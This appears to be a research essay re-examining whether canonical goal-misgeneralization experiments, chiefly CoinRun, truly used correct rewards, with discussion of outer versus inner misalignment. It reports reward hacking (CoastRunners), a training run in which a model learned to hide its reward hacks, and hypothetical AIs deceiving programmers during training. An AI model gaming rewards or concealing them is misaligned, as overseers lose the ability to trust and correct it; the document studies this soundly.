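# Were the Rewards Really Correct? Re-examining the Standard Examples of Goal Misgeneralization

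## The claim that agents learn wrong goals from correct rewards

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine learning system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Two papers gave the idea its present form. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experiments designed to show the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) added further examples and a broader definition. The name came from Rohin Shah of the AI laboratory DeepMind; Langosco's group had first called it "objective robustness failure".

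The two papers claim that a system can end up competently pursuing the wrong goal even though every reward it received in training was correct. This is more specific than the undisputed observation that trained systems often do badly in unfamiliar conditions. Most of the evidence comes from a handful of small experiments in simulated worlds, and judging them requires knowing how training by reward works.

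### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, usually a simulation. At each step the agent observes the current state, takes an action, and receives the next state and a number called the reward. According to *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent uses this loop to improve its policy, the rule that turns states into actions. In the experiments discussed here, the policy is a neural network that takes in a picture or map of the surroundings and outputs a probability for each possible action. Designers write the reward function, the rule that produces the rewards, in advance. Training then adjusts the network so that actions leading to more reward become more likely.

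Training usually proceeds in episodes. An episode, in the account of *Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2022), is a finite run of actions that ends when the agent reaches a final state, such as a collision in a navigation simulator. Designers often add a cut-off after a fixed number of steps, the episode length. The quantity that training pushes up is the expected total of the rewards, with later rewards counting for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number below one known as the discount factor, the total is

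r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Langosco and colleagues set γ to 0.999, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 90 percent of its full value, and one 1,000 steps away for about 37 percent. If γ were 0.9, a reward 100 steps away would count for almost nothing.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, placed an agent in a new 8-by-8 maze each episode, along with one object of fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agent sees an image of the maze and can move in four directions. Reaching the cross earns +1 and ends the episode, while every other step gives −0.1. The episode also ends after 200 steps. Before discounting, an agent that reaches the cross on its tenth move collects 0.1 in total, and one that wanders until the cut-off collects −20. The reward function therefore rewards reaching the cross quickly, which is what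 the designers wanted.

The training distribution is the range of situations an agent meets in training and how often each occurs. Researchers can stop training and run the finished policy on situations outside that range. Brown and Young did this by putting two objects in the maze at once. An agent trained on red crosses might now face a red ring and a black cross, and no reward it received determines which one it should go to. The agents' choices nonetheless followed a pattern that nobody had specified. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on three quarters of the pairings, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object in about 90 percent of the rest.

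### How correct feedback can leave the goal open

Shah and colleagues give a small worked example without a neural network. A program books flights for a user named Alice. It scores each flight on price, number of stops and whether it flies at night, and it searches for feature weights that predict her past bookings. Alice's own weights are −1 for price, −5 for each stop and −3 for a night flight. In one past booking, she chose a nonstop night flight at a price of 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. Her weights give these flights scores of −10, −12 and −13, so the nonstop flight scores highest.

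The weights 1, −5 and 2 describe someone who likes expensive flights at night. They give scores of 9, 1 and 3, so the nonstop flight again scores highest. The second booking in the training data also fits both sets of weights. The program can therefore settle on the wrong weights even though the data accurately records what Alice chose. The error appears only when the program gets a new list of flights and picks the one Alice would like least.

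This condition is called underspecification, meaning that the training data fit several solutions that behave differently elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about it in reinforcement learning. The paper compares the intended goal with a proxy goal, a different goal that earns about the same reward in training. A distinguishing situation is one in which the two goals call for different actions. Suppose that one in a thousand training situations is distinguishing, and that the total reward in any situation lies between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly then earns an average reward at most 0.001 below the best possible, because its behaviour in all other situations is also best for the intended goal. Training uses limited computation and does not always find the exact optimum.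 If it stops within 0.001 of the optimum, it may stop at this policy.

The proof assumes that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing situations, so the result does not depend on a faulty reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a related result for systems that answer questions. Even if all the training labels are correct, such a system may learn to give the answers a human evaluator would give instead of the true ones.

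The claim that agents can learn wrong goals from correct rewards therefore follows almost from mathematics alone. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that their theorem does not model which of the permitted policies a network will tend to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect a network to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is easier to identify or yields reward more often along the way. This is a conjecture about real networks that only experiments can support.

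### Two definitions

A policy can fail outside its training without having a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This loss of skills is called capability misgeneralization. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it kept avoiding obstacles as it followed the partner. The second failure was worse, because it earned a large negative reward, whereas standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

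To draw this line formally, Langosco and colleagues borrowed a test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The test compares two ways of predicting what a system does. One treats the system as a device, a fixed table from inputs to outputs. The other treats it as an agent, something that acts to bring about a goal. Newton's laws predict a stone's fall better than a wish to reach the ground would, so the stone is a device. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. Describing a network that plays the board game Go at a high level as a device takes a huge list of numbers, while the agent description, "it tries to win", is short and predicts a good deal of what the network does.

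In symbols, let τ be a trajectory, the record of what the system observed and did. The agent model gives τ a probability p_agt(τ). One obtains it by taking each candidate goal in turn, working out how likely a nearly perfect pursuer of that goal would be to produce τ, and averaging over the goals. The device model gives p_dev(τ) in the same way, averaging over input-output rules. For Langosco and colleagues, a policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the test environment is low and, on average over the trajectories it produces there,

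p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

In other words, the system performs badly on the intended goal, but assuming that it pursues some goal explains its behaviour better than assuming that it runs through a fixed set of reactions. If both assumptions are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent as p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

Langosco and colleagues checked the formula on a 20-by-20 grid with four kinds of path. In the two middle columns of the table, a lower figure means a better fit.

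| Path | Misfit of agent model (−log p_agt) | Misfit of device model (−log p_dev) | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal in its usual cell | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the usual cell after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps until the path meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

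The formula sorts the paths as intended, classifying the second row (the wrong goal) as an agent and the third (the lost skill) as a device. But the researchers generated these paths by rule to have those properties, rather than taking them from a trained network. Their device model was also a weak competitor. It reacts only to the type of cell directly in front of it, so it can match a well-timed turn in open ground only by luck. The check shows that the inequality behaves sensibly on clear cases, but not that a trained game-playing agent satisfies it.

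Nobody computed the inequality for the trained agents. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. In the games, they watched what the agent did, proposed a goal that would explain it, and treated one plausible proxy goal as enough to call the agent "goal-directed". That label therefore depends on an observer's judgement in the experiments that people cite.

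Shah and colleagues drop the two models and work with tasks. On their definition a system is capable of a task in some setting if brief tuning, for instance on a small amount of extra data, would make it do the task well there, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well with no tuning at all. Goal misgeneralization occurs when three things hold in the test setting: the system is capable of what the intended goal requires, its behaviour is not consistent with that goal, and its behaviour is consistent with some other goal. They call their account of capability provisional, and they do not require any representation of a goal inside the network. (Whether a goal in this thin sense deserves the name is a dispute of its own.)

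The practical difference lies in the first condition. An agent that cannot make out the rewarded object in the test images might travel skilfully to some other place. Its reward would be low and its path would look purposeful, so it would meet the definition of Langosco and colleagues. Shah and colleagues would count the case as a failure of capability if a little tuning could not get the agent to the object. The verdict therefore depends partly on what the agent can observe and on evidence that it could have done the intended task in the test.

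### Why the reward has to be correct

The older and more familiar failure is specification gaming, in which an agent scores well on a misspecified reward by doing something its designers did not want. The standard example, from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for progress around it. The trained agent circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without finishing the race.

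Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by how the agent scores on its training reward. Both involve unwanted behavior, but the boat scores high, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores low because it pursues a different goal. Shah and colleagues distinguish them by the feedback, which is incorrect in specification gaming and underspecified in goal misgeneralization. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same two terms but applies them to the specification rather than to the feedback, which suggests that people mean different things by a "correct" specification.

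Whether the reward was correct affects both what an experiment shows and how designers can fix the problem. If one of the new experiments turns out to have rewarded the wrong thing, the agent did what it was rewarded for, and the experiment shows only that bad rewards lead to bad behaviour, which CoastRunners had shown in 2016. Designers can repair a faulty reward function once they find the fault. But if an agent learned a wrong goal from a correct reward, more work on the reward would not help, and designers would have to change something else, such as making the training more varied.

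A reward function that looks reasonable may also turn out to be incorrect. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the CoastRunners score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, but the targets were laid out so that an agent could score highly without finishing. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) concludes that the reward has to be considered together with the whole environment. For the experiments on goal misgeneralization, this means examining the levels, episode length, discount factor and observations, and then checking whether the test measured what the researchers thought it did.

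The claim has become a standard part of the case for worrying about advanced AI. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) brought it to general readers in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, use the coin-collecting game CoinRun to show that the problem can arise even with a perfect goal specification. They call the game's goal "correctly specified" because picking up the coin earns a reward and nothing else does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written for policymakers, uses the coin experiment as its example of goal misgeneralization, which it contrasts with misspecified goals. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim. It lists several of the experiments as wrong goals learned "despite correct specifications" and calls such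 studies the most direct empirical evidence that goals emerge spontaneously in AI systems.

The experiments were meant to show that agents can learn wrong goals from correct rewards, not how often they do. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to display the failure, so these are little evidence of how likely it is in practice. One sound example is enough to show that the failure can happen, but an example with a hidden fault in the reward doesn't count towards this.

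Four cases do most of this work:

- In CoinRun, a platform game, Langosco and colleagues kept the coin at the right-hand end of every training level and moved it for the test, which makes this a controlled experiment built to show the effect.
- The keys-and-chests maze, also theirs, is a controlled experiment that pays only for opening chests and changes the balance between training and test, from twice as many chests as keys to twice as many keys as chests.
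- In the monster-and-shield gridworld, a controlled experiment by Shah and colleagues, agents trained on episodes of 25 steps face a test of 200 steps, so that the new situation arises simply from letting the agent run longer.
- The cultural-transmission agents, which learned to visit spheres in the company of an expert partner and then met a partner that took a wrong order, come from a project with another purpose, and so offer a case that researchers found instead of one they built.

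## Telling a faulty reward from faulty generalization

We ask the same seven questions about every case that follows, to check for any mistake in the reward, the training set-up or the test.

1. Did the reward code pay rightly in every training state?
2. Would the same code pay rightly in the test states?
3. Did training contain distinguishing situations?
4. Did the episode length, the discount factor or the rule for ending an episode change which behaviour was best?
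5. Could the agent perceive the difference between the intended goal and the proxy goal, and did an auxiliary loss (an extra training signal added to the reward) push it towards one of them?
6. Did the researchers state the intended goal before they saw the result?
7. Was the test score low compared with what an agent could have achieved there?

### What a bad answer would mean

The most serious problem would be a reward given during training for something the designers did not want the agent to do. We can look for such cases in the training record. The CoastRunners boat, for example, was rewarded in this way on every lap of its lagoon.

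A reward function's code can also be right in every state that came up in training and wrong elsewhere. For example, it might mistakenly give +100 for stepping into lava in a gridworld whose training levels contain no lava. The mistake has no effect in training. In a test level with lava, however, an agent scores higher by stepping into it than by staying out, so the score no longer measures whether the agent does what its designers want.

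A reward isn't faulty just because training lacked situations that distinguish the intended goal from another one, but that lack makes misgeneralization less surprising. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks a user for the values of unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Every sample had exactly two unknowns, so all ten fit the rule "ask something, then compute". When then given 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. This would have been much more surprising if the samples had also shown expressions without unknowns being handled correctly.

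The discount factor and the rules for ending an episode can change the best behaviour even when the reward function stays the same. Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 1 in 5 steps or a reward of 3 in 20 steps, but not both. With a discount factor of 0.999, the distant reward is worth 2.94 and the near one 0.995, so an ideal agent goes for the distant one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the distant reward is worth only 0.36 and the near one 0.59, so the agent should take the near one. It should also do so if the episode ends after 15 steps. In Brown and Young's maze, each step gives a reward of -0.1 until the agent reaches the object and gets +1. If the maze also had a pit that ended the episode with no extra penalty, an agent standing beside it would do better (before discounting) to jump in whenever the object was more than 12 moves away. Someone who saw only the jump might suspect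 that the agent had a strange goal, even though it was maximizing the reward the designers wrote.

An agent cannot act on a difference that its observations leave out. If red and green objects look identical in the image it receives, no amount of reward will teach it to prefer red, and its indifference is not evidence about its goals. Auxiliary losses can influence more subtly which goal an agent learns. Designers may, for example, train the network to predict where some object is. This extra signal doesn't reward any action, but it makes the object's position readily available inside the network, which may make a goal involving that object easier to learn than the intended one.

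The intended goal has to be recorded before the test, because almost any behaviour fails some goal that one can think up afterwards. The Gopher example meets this condition, since its prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. The team behind it also tried many other set-ups that were never published. In one, they guessed that a language model that summarized news would learn to value stating real-world facts, and would invent some when it summarized essays that contained none. One of them recalled that the model sometimes did this, but that its behaviour on the whole looked odd rather than purposeful, and they dropped the set-up. Discarding failed attempts does not weaken an existence proof, which requires only one valid example.

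A low score counts against an agent only if a better one was available. Shah and colleagues built a gridworld in which the agent earns reward by chopping trees, and trees grow back faster when more of them are left. The agent learns continuously, with no separate test phase. At first it chops badly, and about ten trees remain standing. As it improves, its reward rises until it cuts down the last few trees in most copies of the world. It then earns almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learns to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remain, and its reward recovers. The recovery proves that a better score was possible. It is weaker evidence that the agent was already capable of that score when the trees ran out, because Shah and colleagues count an agent as capable of a task if quick tuning would be enough to get it to perform the task, and this agent took a long time to recover.

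### Whether a change of situation counts against the objective

Researchers disagree about which of these faults belong to the reward. They usually argue in terms of outer and inner misalignment, which Shah and colleagues match to specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. This match uses three objectives: the ideal objective designers have in mind, the design objective they use to build the system, and the revealed objective that best describes what the system does. Outer misalignment is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and inner misalignment is a gap between the design and revealed objectives. Researchers disagree about how much of the training set-up belongs to the design objective.

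John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, includes the training situations. If rₜ is the reward at step t, training looks for the policy

π* = argmax_π E[ Σₜ rₜ | π ],

that is, the policy with the highest expected total reward, where the expectation E runs over the training distribution. Suppose that the trained policy behaves badly in use. If it is optimal by this formula, then reward and training situations together were a poor stand-in for what the designers wanted, and the failure is outer. If it is not optimal, the search fell short, and only then does Wentworth call the failure inner. He illustrates this with human evolution. Birth control pills did not exist in the ancestral environment, so wanting them cost no offspring there, and the trouble came with the change of environment. He counts that as outer. Masturbation was possible all along and presumably a little wasteful, so a perfect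 optimizer would have removed it, and he counts it as inner.

The reasoning is valid, but it makes the verdict depend on tiny differences. In the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a policy with a proxy goal loses at most 0.001 of reward when one training situation in a thousand is distinguishing. If it loses any reward, Wentworth has to call this imperfect optimization. Without that one situation, the policy would behave the same way in use, but it would be optimal and count as the product of a bad objective. A designer would treat both cases as the same problem and add more distinguishing situations.

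Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that Wentworth's view leaves almost no failures to count as inner. Training never matches use exactly, so nearly every failure that first appears in use would count as outer. Even a failure that occurred in training and survived there could be blamed on its rarity in the data, which is also a matter of the training distribution. Ngo added that people had coined the term "inner alignment" for a particular kind of bad generalization. Wentworth answered that designers do have to ensure good behaviour under the shifts they care about, and that this is possible in principle; methods for learning causal structure aim at it. His answer is a fair account of what designers are responsible for, but it does not help them decide whether to rewrite the reward or vary the levels, and the claim that the rewards were correct is about that choice. On Wentworth's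 terms, a training set in which the coin is always at the right-hand end is already a faulty objective, so CoinRun could not show that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward.

Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who introduced the outer/inner distinction, calls an objective function aligned if every model that is optimal for it, given perfect optimization and unlimited data, is aligned. Unlimited data includes everything the system will meet in use, so gaps in the training situations don't affect whether the objective counts as aligned. A system that behaves well only until its training ends must fail on some of that data, so Hubinger always classes deception as an inner failure.

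Wentworth replied that unlimited data still doesn't determine the proportions of different situations. Training that maximizes an average trades rare cases against common ones, so a mix with 25 percent training situations can have a different optimum from one with 98 percent. Hubinger responded that in supervised learning a perfect score requires the right output on every data point, however rare, and that in reinforcement learning one can use the environment the system will actually meet. The claim about supervised learning holds only if the same input always has the same label. Wentworth's counterexample is a medical scan that contains too little information to determine whether the patient has cancer. If 30 percent of patients with a certain scan have cancer in the training data but 60 percent do in use, the best guess changes from "no cancer" to "cancer", and a system that learned the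 first guess fails even though every label was true.

This difficulty is smaller in a game whose code always gives the same reward for the same state and action, but it returns if the agent sees only part of the state. Hubinger's standard also oddly implies that the reward function in the lava world is faulty even if no agent ever collected the +100.

### Rewards that nobody gave

In 2023, Rohin Shah addressed such hypothetical rewards in a quiz for more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In one scenario, programmers reward an AI system for useful changes to a codebase and always judge correctly which changes are useful. Once deployed, the system builds farms in which captive humans spend all day approving worthless changes. The second scenario is the same except that the system had noticed it was in training and wrote useful code to trick the programmers. Most of the researchers classified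 the first scenario as outer misalignment, and almost all classified the second as inner misalignment. These answers are inconsistent because the first scenario leaves open whether the system was tricking the programmers. If the second is clearly inner misalignment, the first must be either inner or ambiguous.

Shah compares several ways to sort such failures. Objective-based sorting means finding the gap between the ideal, design and revealed objectives. This requires knowing what the design objective was in situations that never arose. It could have been how well the code implements the feature or the chance that a programmer approves it, since the two coincide in training. Feedback-based sorting considers only whether the feedback on the actual training data was good. This is useful in practice because it points to the right repair, but it still depends on what "good" means. If good feedback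 rewards useful code, both scenarios are failures of generalization. If it rewards such code only when the system wrote it for the right reasons, the scenario with the trick becomes a failure of feedback, because the programmers rewarded an attempt to deceive them.

Shah advises people to stop sorting arbitrary failures into faulty reward and faulty generalization, but he makes an exception for CoastRunners and CoinRun. He considers CoinRun clear because its reward is a program, so people agree on what reward it would have given in a new level. But someone still has to decide whether that reward is right, as with CoastRunners, whose score was also a program.

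A commenter on Shah's post thought it was misguided to appeal to hypothetical rewards. Researchers can often find out what reward a system would have received by querying the code or asking the labellers, but a reward that was never given in training cannot have shaped the model. Shah accepted this as another reason to distrust objective-based sorting. The commenter is right about causes, since deleting the +100 for lava before training, with everything else unchanged, would produce the same agent. But researchers also use the reward code to score the test. Langosco and colleagues define the failure partly by low reward in the test environment, so an error in the code there can create an apparent failure or hide a real one without having caused any of the agent's behaviour. Checking the training rewards can establish whether the agent learned from correct feedback, but the test rewards also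 have to be correct for the measurement to be reliable.

Ngo (2022), in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, also starts by using the original reward to separate the two failures, according to how each scores on it. He thinks this works when training and test are fairly similar, as when a Go program moves from artificial opponents to human ones. Under large shifts, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward, which makes the distinction less clear. He therefore suggests classifying failures by cause, based on how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. The rewards were at fault if correcting a few data points would have been enough, and generalization was at fault if the learner's inductive biases (its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well) would have led to the misbehaviour despite almost any change to the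 rewards.

Shah objects to sorting failures by cause because a failure often has no single root cause. Ngo's measure also does not separate a wrong reward from a weak one. In the earlier case with one distinguishing situation in a thousand, a policy that pursues the proxy goal loses 0.001. If the rewards in that situation were multiplied by 100, the policy would lose 0.1, and training would be far more likely to correct it. Changing a thousandth of the data would therefore have prevented the failure, even though every reward was already right. This case should count as one in which correct rewards produced a wrong goal.

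In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Soares (2023) objects to the word "misgeneralization" because it suggests that a system had the right concept and extended it badly. Soares imagines two AI systems that tell jokes and buy people flowers in training. One pursues a distorted concept of happiness, and when it becomes powerful it locks everyone in cells and drugs them. The other never aimed at happiness; a balance of other drives, such as those for energy and memory, happened to produce friendly behaviour until conditions changed. In Soares's view, the word also doesn't fit the primates that invented condoms, because they had no concept of genetic fitness to extend.

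Commenters replied that the "mis" refers to the programmer's intention, as when a programmer complains that her software did the wrong thing. One of them still thought the word suggests some natural, correct generalization, and proposed "malgeneralization" instead. If the defence is right, the word has a meaning only relative to what the designers wanted, which is one more reason to write that down beforehand. Another participant in the discussion, who co-wrote the paper by Langosco and colleagues, argued that the system that drugs people is not a case of goal misgeneralization, because an agent rewarded for making humans happy still does well on its training objective when it makes them happy in unintended ways. This argument applies the reward to a situation far outside training, which the same participant conceded is "generally sketchy".

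### InstructGPT, the undecided case

When people supply the rewards, there is no code to run. One reader of Shah's quiz argued that the scoring rule is then ill-defined from the start, and that separating reward from learning is really useful only when the reward is a program. InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to make it helpful, truthful and harmless, illustrates this difficulty. Shah and colleagues call it a "possible example" of goal misgeneralization, but elsewhere in the same paper they count it among their two examples found in the wild.

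A user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and InstructGPT gave detailed advice. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 responded to the same prompt with a list of similar questions, so the informative style probably came from the fine-tuning. Shah and colleagues speculate that the fine-tuning included few harmful questions. On harmless questions, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless the question is harmful" produce the same output, so the model may have learned the simpler rule, which would be goal misgeneralization.

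But OpenAI had told its labellers, the people who compared the model's answers, to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training. They might have preferred the thief's guide to a refusal, in which case the model was doing what it had been rewarded for. One of InstructGPT's authors guessed that the rewards for such answers were quite noisy, with some labellers in favour and others against.

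The presenters later offered a counterfactual test. If the labellers would have preferred a polite refusal from the model, the case is goal misgeneralization, and otherwise it is specification gaming.

When labellers are noisy, the majority preference used in the counterfactual test can differ from the majority in the training data. Suppose that 40 percent of labellers would prefer the harmful answer to a refusal. Most would prefer the refusal, so by the counterfactual test the model misgeneralized. Now suppose that the training data contained five such comparisons, each judged by one labeller. There is about a 32 percent chance that at least three of the five labels favoured the harmful answer. In that case the model learned from feedback that mostly favoured harmful advice, even though most labellers would have preferred a refusal. If the data contained no harmful questions, there was no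 feedback on them that could have been wrong, and the labellers' hypothetical opinions had no effect on the model.

To settle the case, we would need to know from the comparisons themselves how many concerned harmful questions, how often a refusal was among the options, and which answer won. Shah and colleagues had only one author's guess. The intended goal is also unclear, because OpenAI wanted a harmless model but told its labellers to prioritize helpfulness over harmlessness. InstructGPT may well be a real instance of goal misgeneralization, but it cannot serve as an existence proof.

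### A penalty in the wrong place

Google had better records when it examined a mistake in its own training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (another name for specification gaming) accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

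The run was small and not part of any production model. During it, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent, so anyone who looked only at those terms would have thought the penalty was working. But solution characteristics associated with hacking increased by 26 percent, and the share of hacks that were silent rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If those characteristics track the number of hacks, silent hacks became about four times as common. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, and this comparison is the evidence that the penalty caused the silence.

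The feedback lowered this model's reward for mentioning a hack. Without the training record, an observer could have concluded that the designers had correctly penalized hacking and the model had learned to conceal its hacks instead of stopping. That would look like a wrong goal learned from correct feedback. Someone who watches a trained agent run past a coin has no more evidence than this observer, and has to check the reward code and the training levels before calling the reward correct.

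## The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is the easiest of the four cases to check because the game has only one source of reward. The agent starts at the left of a two-dimensional level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and everything else gives 0. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023), a paper on the same experiment, adds that an episode also ends if the agent hits lava or a monster, or after 1,000 steps.

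A program generates the levels, so the layout and the dangers differ from one to the next, but the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Shah and colleagues point out that this is the game's default. Nobody put the coin there to make agents fail, and CoinRun's designers made the game to measure how well agents generalize. Langosco and colleagues left the coin there in training and changed only the test.

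Their agent received a single image of the game at each step and had no memory of earlier images. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, and by the end it reliably reached the coin. The researchers then put the coin at a random reachable spot in each test level. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. This happened in several training runs with different random seeds.

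The agent still got the coin in many levels, because the coin often lay in its path as it headed right. When Armstrong and colleagues trained such an agent and ran it on 50,000 test levels, it got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. The failure is visible in the remaining levels. In one, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay behind it.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures of the two kinds of level. When just 2 percent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent missed the coin far less often in the test, and more randomization helped further. The network could therefore learn to go for coins, although it had not done so when every training level had the coin at the end.

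### What the agent had learned instead

The agent might have been heading for the end of the level, heading for the tall wall that the coin always lay beside, or simply moving right. Two further experiments distinguish between these possibilities. They rely on the network's two outputs, called the actor and the critic. The actor chooses the actions. The critic estimates how much reward to expect from the current situation, and training uses these estimates to adjust the actor.

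Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its estimates were much higher near the end of a level than earlier, but the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels most affected the estimate. The end wall affected it at least as much as the coin did, though they concede that the maps don't rule out some effect from the coin.

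To test the actor, they made the end wall permeable. An agent with the goal of being at the wall should stop there or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going. The critic's value estimate peaked just left of the wall, where the coin lies in training. So the actor had learned to move right, and the critic had learned to assign high value to being near the wall. Neither had learned much about the coin. The critic's estimate was accurate in training, where an agent close to the wall was about to get a reward of 10.

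The wall experiment is better evidence than an earlier attempt to look inside a CoinRun network. In the first write-up of the project, the group used tools and a published model from *Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 study led by Jacob Hilton. That model's critic appeared to assign value to the coin on ordinary levels but generally not on levels with a randomly placed coin, which the group took as a sign of what the network had learned. Hilton replied that the model had trained on the original version of the game, which has small grey squares in the top left of the picture, while the levels with randomly placed coins came from a slightly different later version without them. The test had therefore changed the graphics as well as the coin's position, and either change could have altered the critic's response. He also suggested checking whether the network had stopped detecting the coin or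 still detected it but gave it less weight.

Hilton did not doubt the main result. He thought the agent was clearly best described as trying to reach the end of the level. His warning does not apply to the published experiments with the critic and the permeable wall, because they do not depend on the borrowed model.

### How often the agent got the coin by accident

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so a raw success rate is weak evidence of its goal. The natural baseline is a policy that cannot see the coin. Two teams used this baseline and got different results.

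| | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm | PPO | V-MPO |
| Training levels available | 100,000 | Almost 100 million |
| Memory of earlier images | No | Yes |
| Comparison | How often a policy blind to the coin would miss it | The same agent's reward when the coin is invisible |
| Result | The agent missed the coin less often than the blind policy | Nearly identical reward with and without a visible coin |

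Shah and colleagues averaged their results over 10 random seeds and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. They concluded that their agent got its rewards by hitting the coin by chance on its way to the end. Langosco and colleagues' result suggests that their own agent was weakly attracted to the coin. Any of the differences in the table could explain the different results, and so could the way each team scored its runs.

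Armstrong and colleagues used a cruder comparison, a policy that switches randomly between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. It got the coin in 55.50 percent of levels, 3.63 percentage points less than the trained agent. With 50,000 levels, sampling error is only about 0.2 points, too small to explain the gap. But the random policy also runs into lava and monsters. The researchers attribute the gap to the trained agent surviving longer, which takes it past more coins even if it isn't trying to get them. They also report that one of the original experimenters confirmed using a different baseline, so the two papers' scores are not comparable.

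The teams disagree about how completely the agent had learned the wrong goal. An agent slightly attracted to the coin is a less clear example of goal misgeneralization than one that ignores it. But the agent still missed many coins that agents with slightly more varied training collected, so it failed whichever team is right.

### Checking the reward and the set-up

The reward code worked correctly throughout training. It gave a reward of 10 for touching the coin and nothing for anything else, and no agent found a way to collect the 10 without doing so. The same code also works in the test levels, since it rewards touching the coin wherever the coin is.

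What training lacked was any distinguishing situation. Let coin(s) be 1 if the agent is touching the coin in state s and 0 otherwise, and let end(s) be 1 if it has reached the end of the level. In the training levels these always coincide, so

10 · coin(s) = 10 · end(s) for every training state s.

Armstrong and colleagues likewise write that the two reward functions are equal on the training levels. Every policy therefore earns the same total under both, and an algorithm that learns only from the rewards has no basis for choosing between the goals, however long it trains. The theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues involves a small loss of reward, but here there is none.

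More levels of the same kind do not help either. Shah and colleagues used about a thousand times as many training levels as Langosco and colleagues, and their agent still failed. The original paper says in its discussion of related work that the training left the link between situation and reward underspecified, so failure was unavoidable unless the network happened to favour the intended goal. This makes the specification faulty if the training levels count as part of it, but the fault is not in any reward the agent received.

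Neither the discount factor nor the end of the episode gave the agent a reason to leave the coin. Suppose it has run past a coin and could get back to it in 50 steps. With a discount factor of 0.999, the coin is still worth 10 × 0.999⁵⁰, or about 9.5. Going back may be dangerous, but dying carries no penalty, and standing at the wall earns no reward. The agent also has plenty of time, since an episode can last 1,000 steps and it reached the end wall after about 35 in a typical test episode that Langosco and colleagues plot.

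It is harder to establish what the agent could see, because the picture scrolls with the agent and shows only part of a level. Armstrong and colleagues print a frame in which the coin is visible behind the agent as it jumps against the wall. But the frame comes from a single level, and the coin may be less clear in the small image the network gets. The agents trained with the coin placed randomly in 2 percent of levels provide better evidence. They worked from the same kind of image and learned to collect coins all over the level, so the image must contain enough information to find them.

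The agent trained by Langosco and colleagues could not remember a coin that had scrolled out of view, so its failure to turn back for one is not evidence about its goal, but passing a coin still on the screen is. Shah and colleagues replicated the failure using a network with memory, so forgetting does not explain it.

The training signal included a small bonus for varying the agent's actions and the usual critic loss. Neither was defined in terms of coins or walls, so no auxiliary loss pushed the agent towards the wall.

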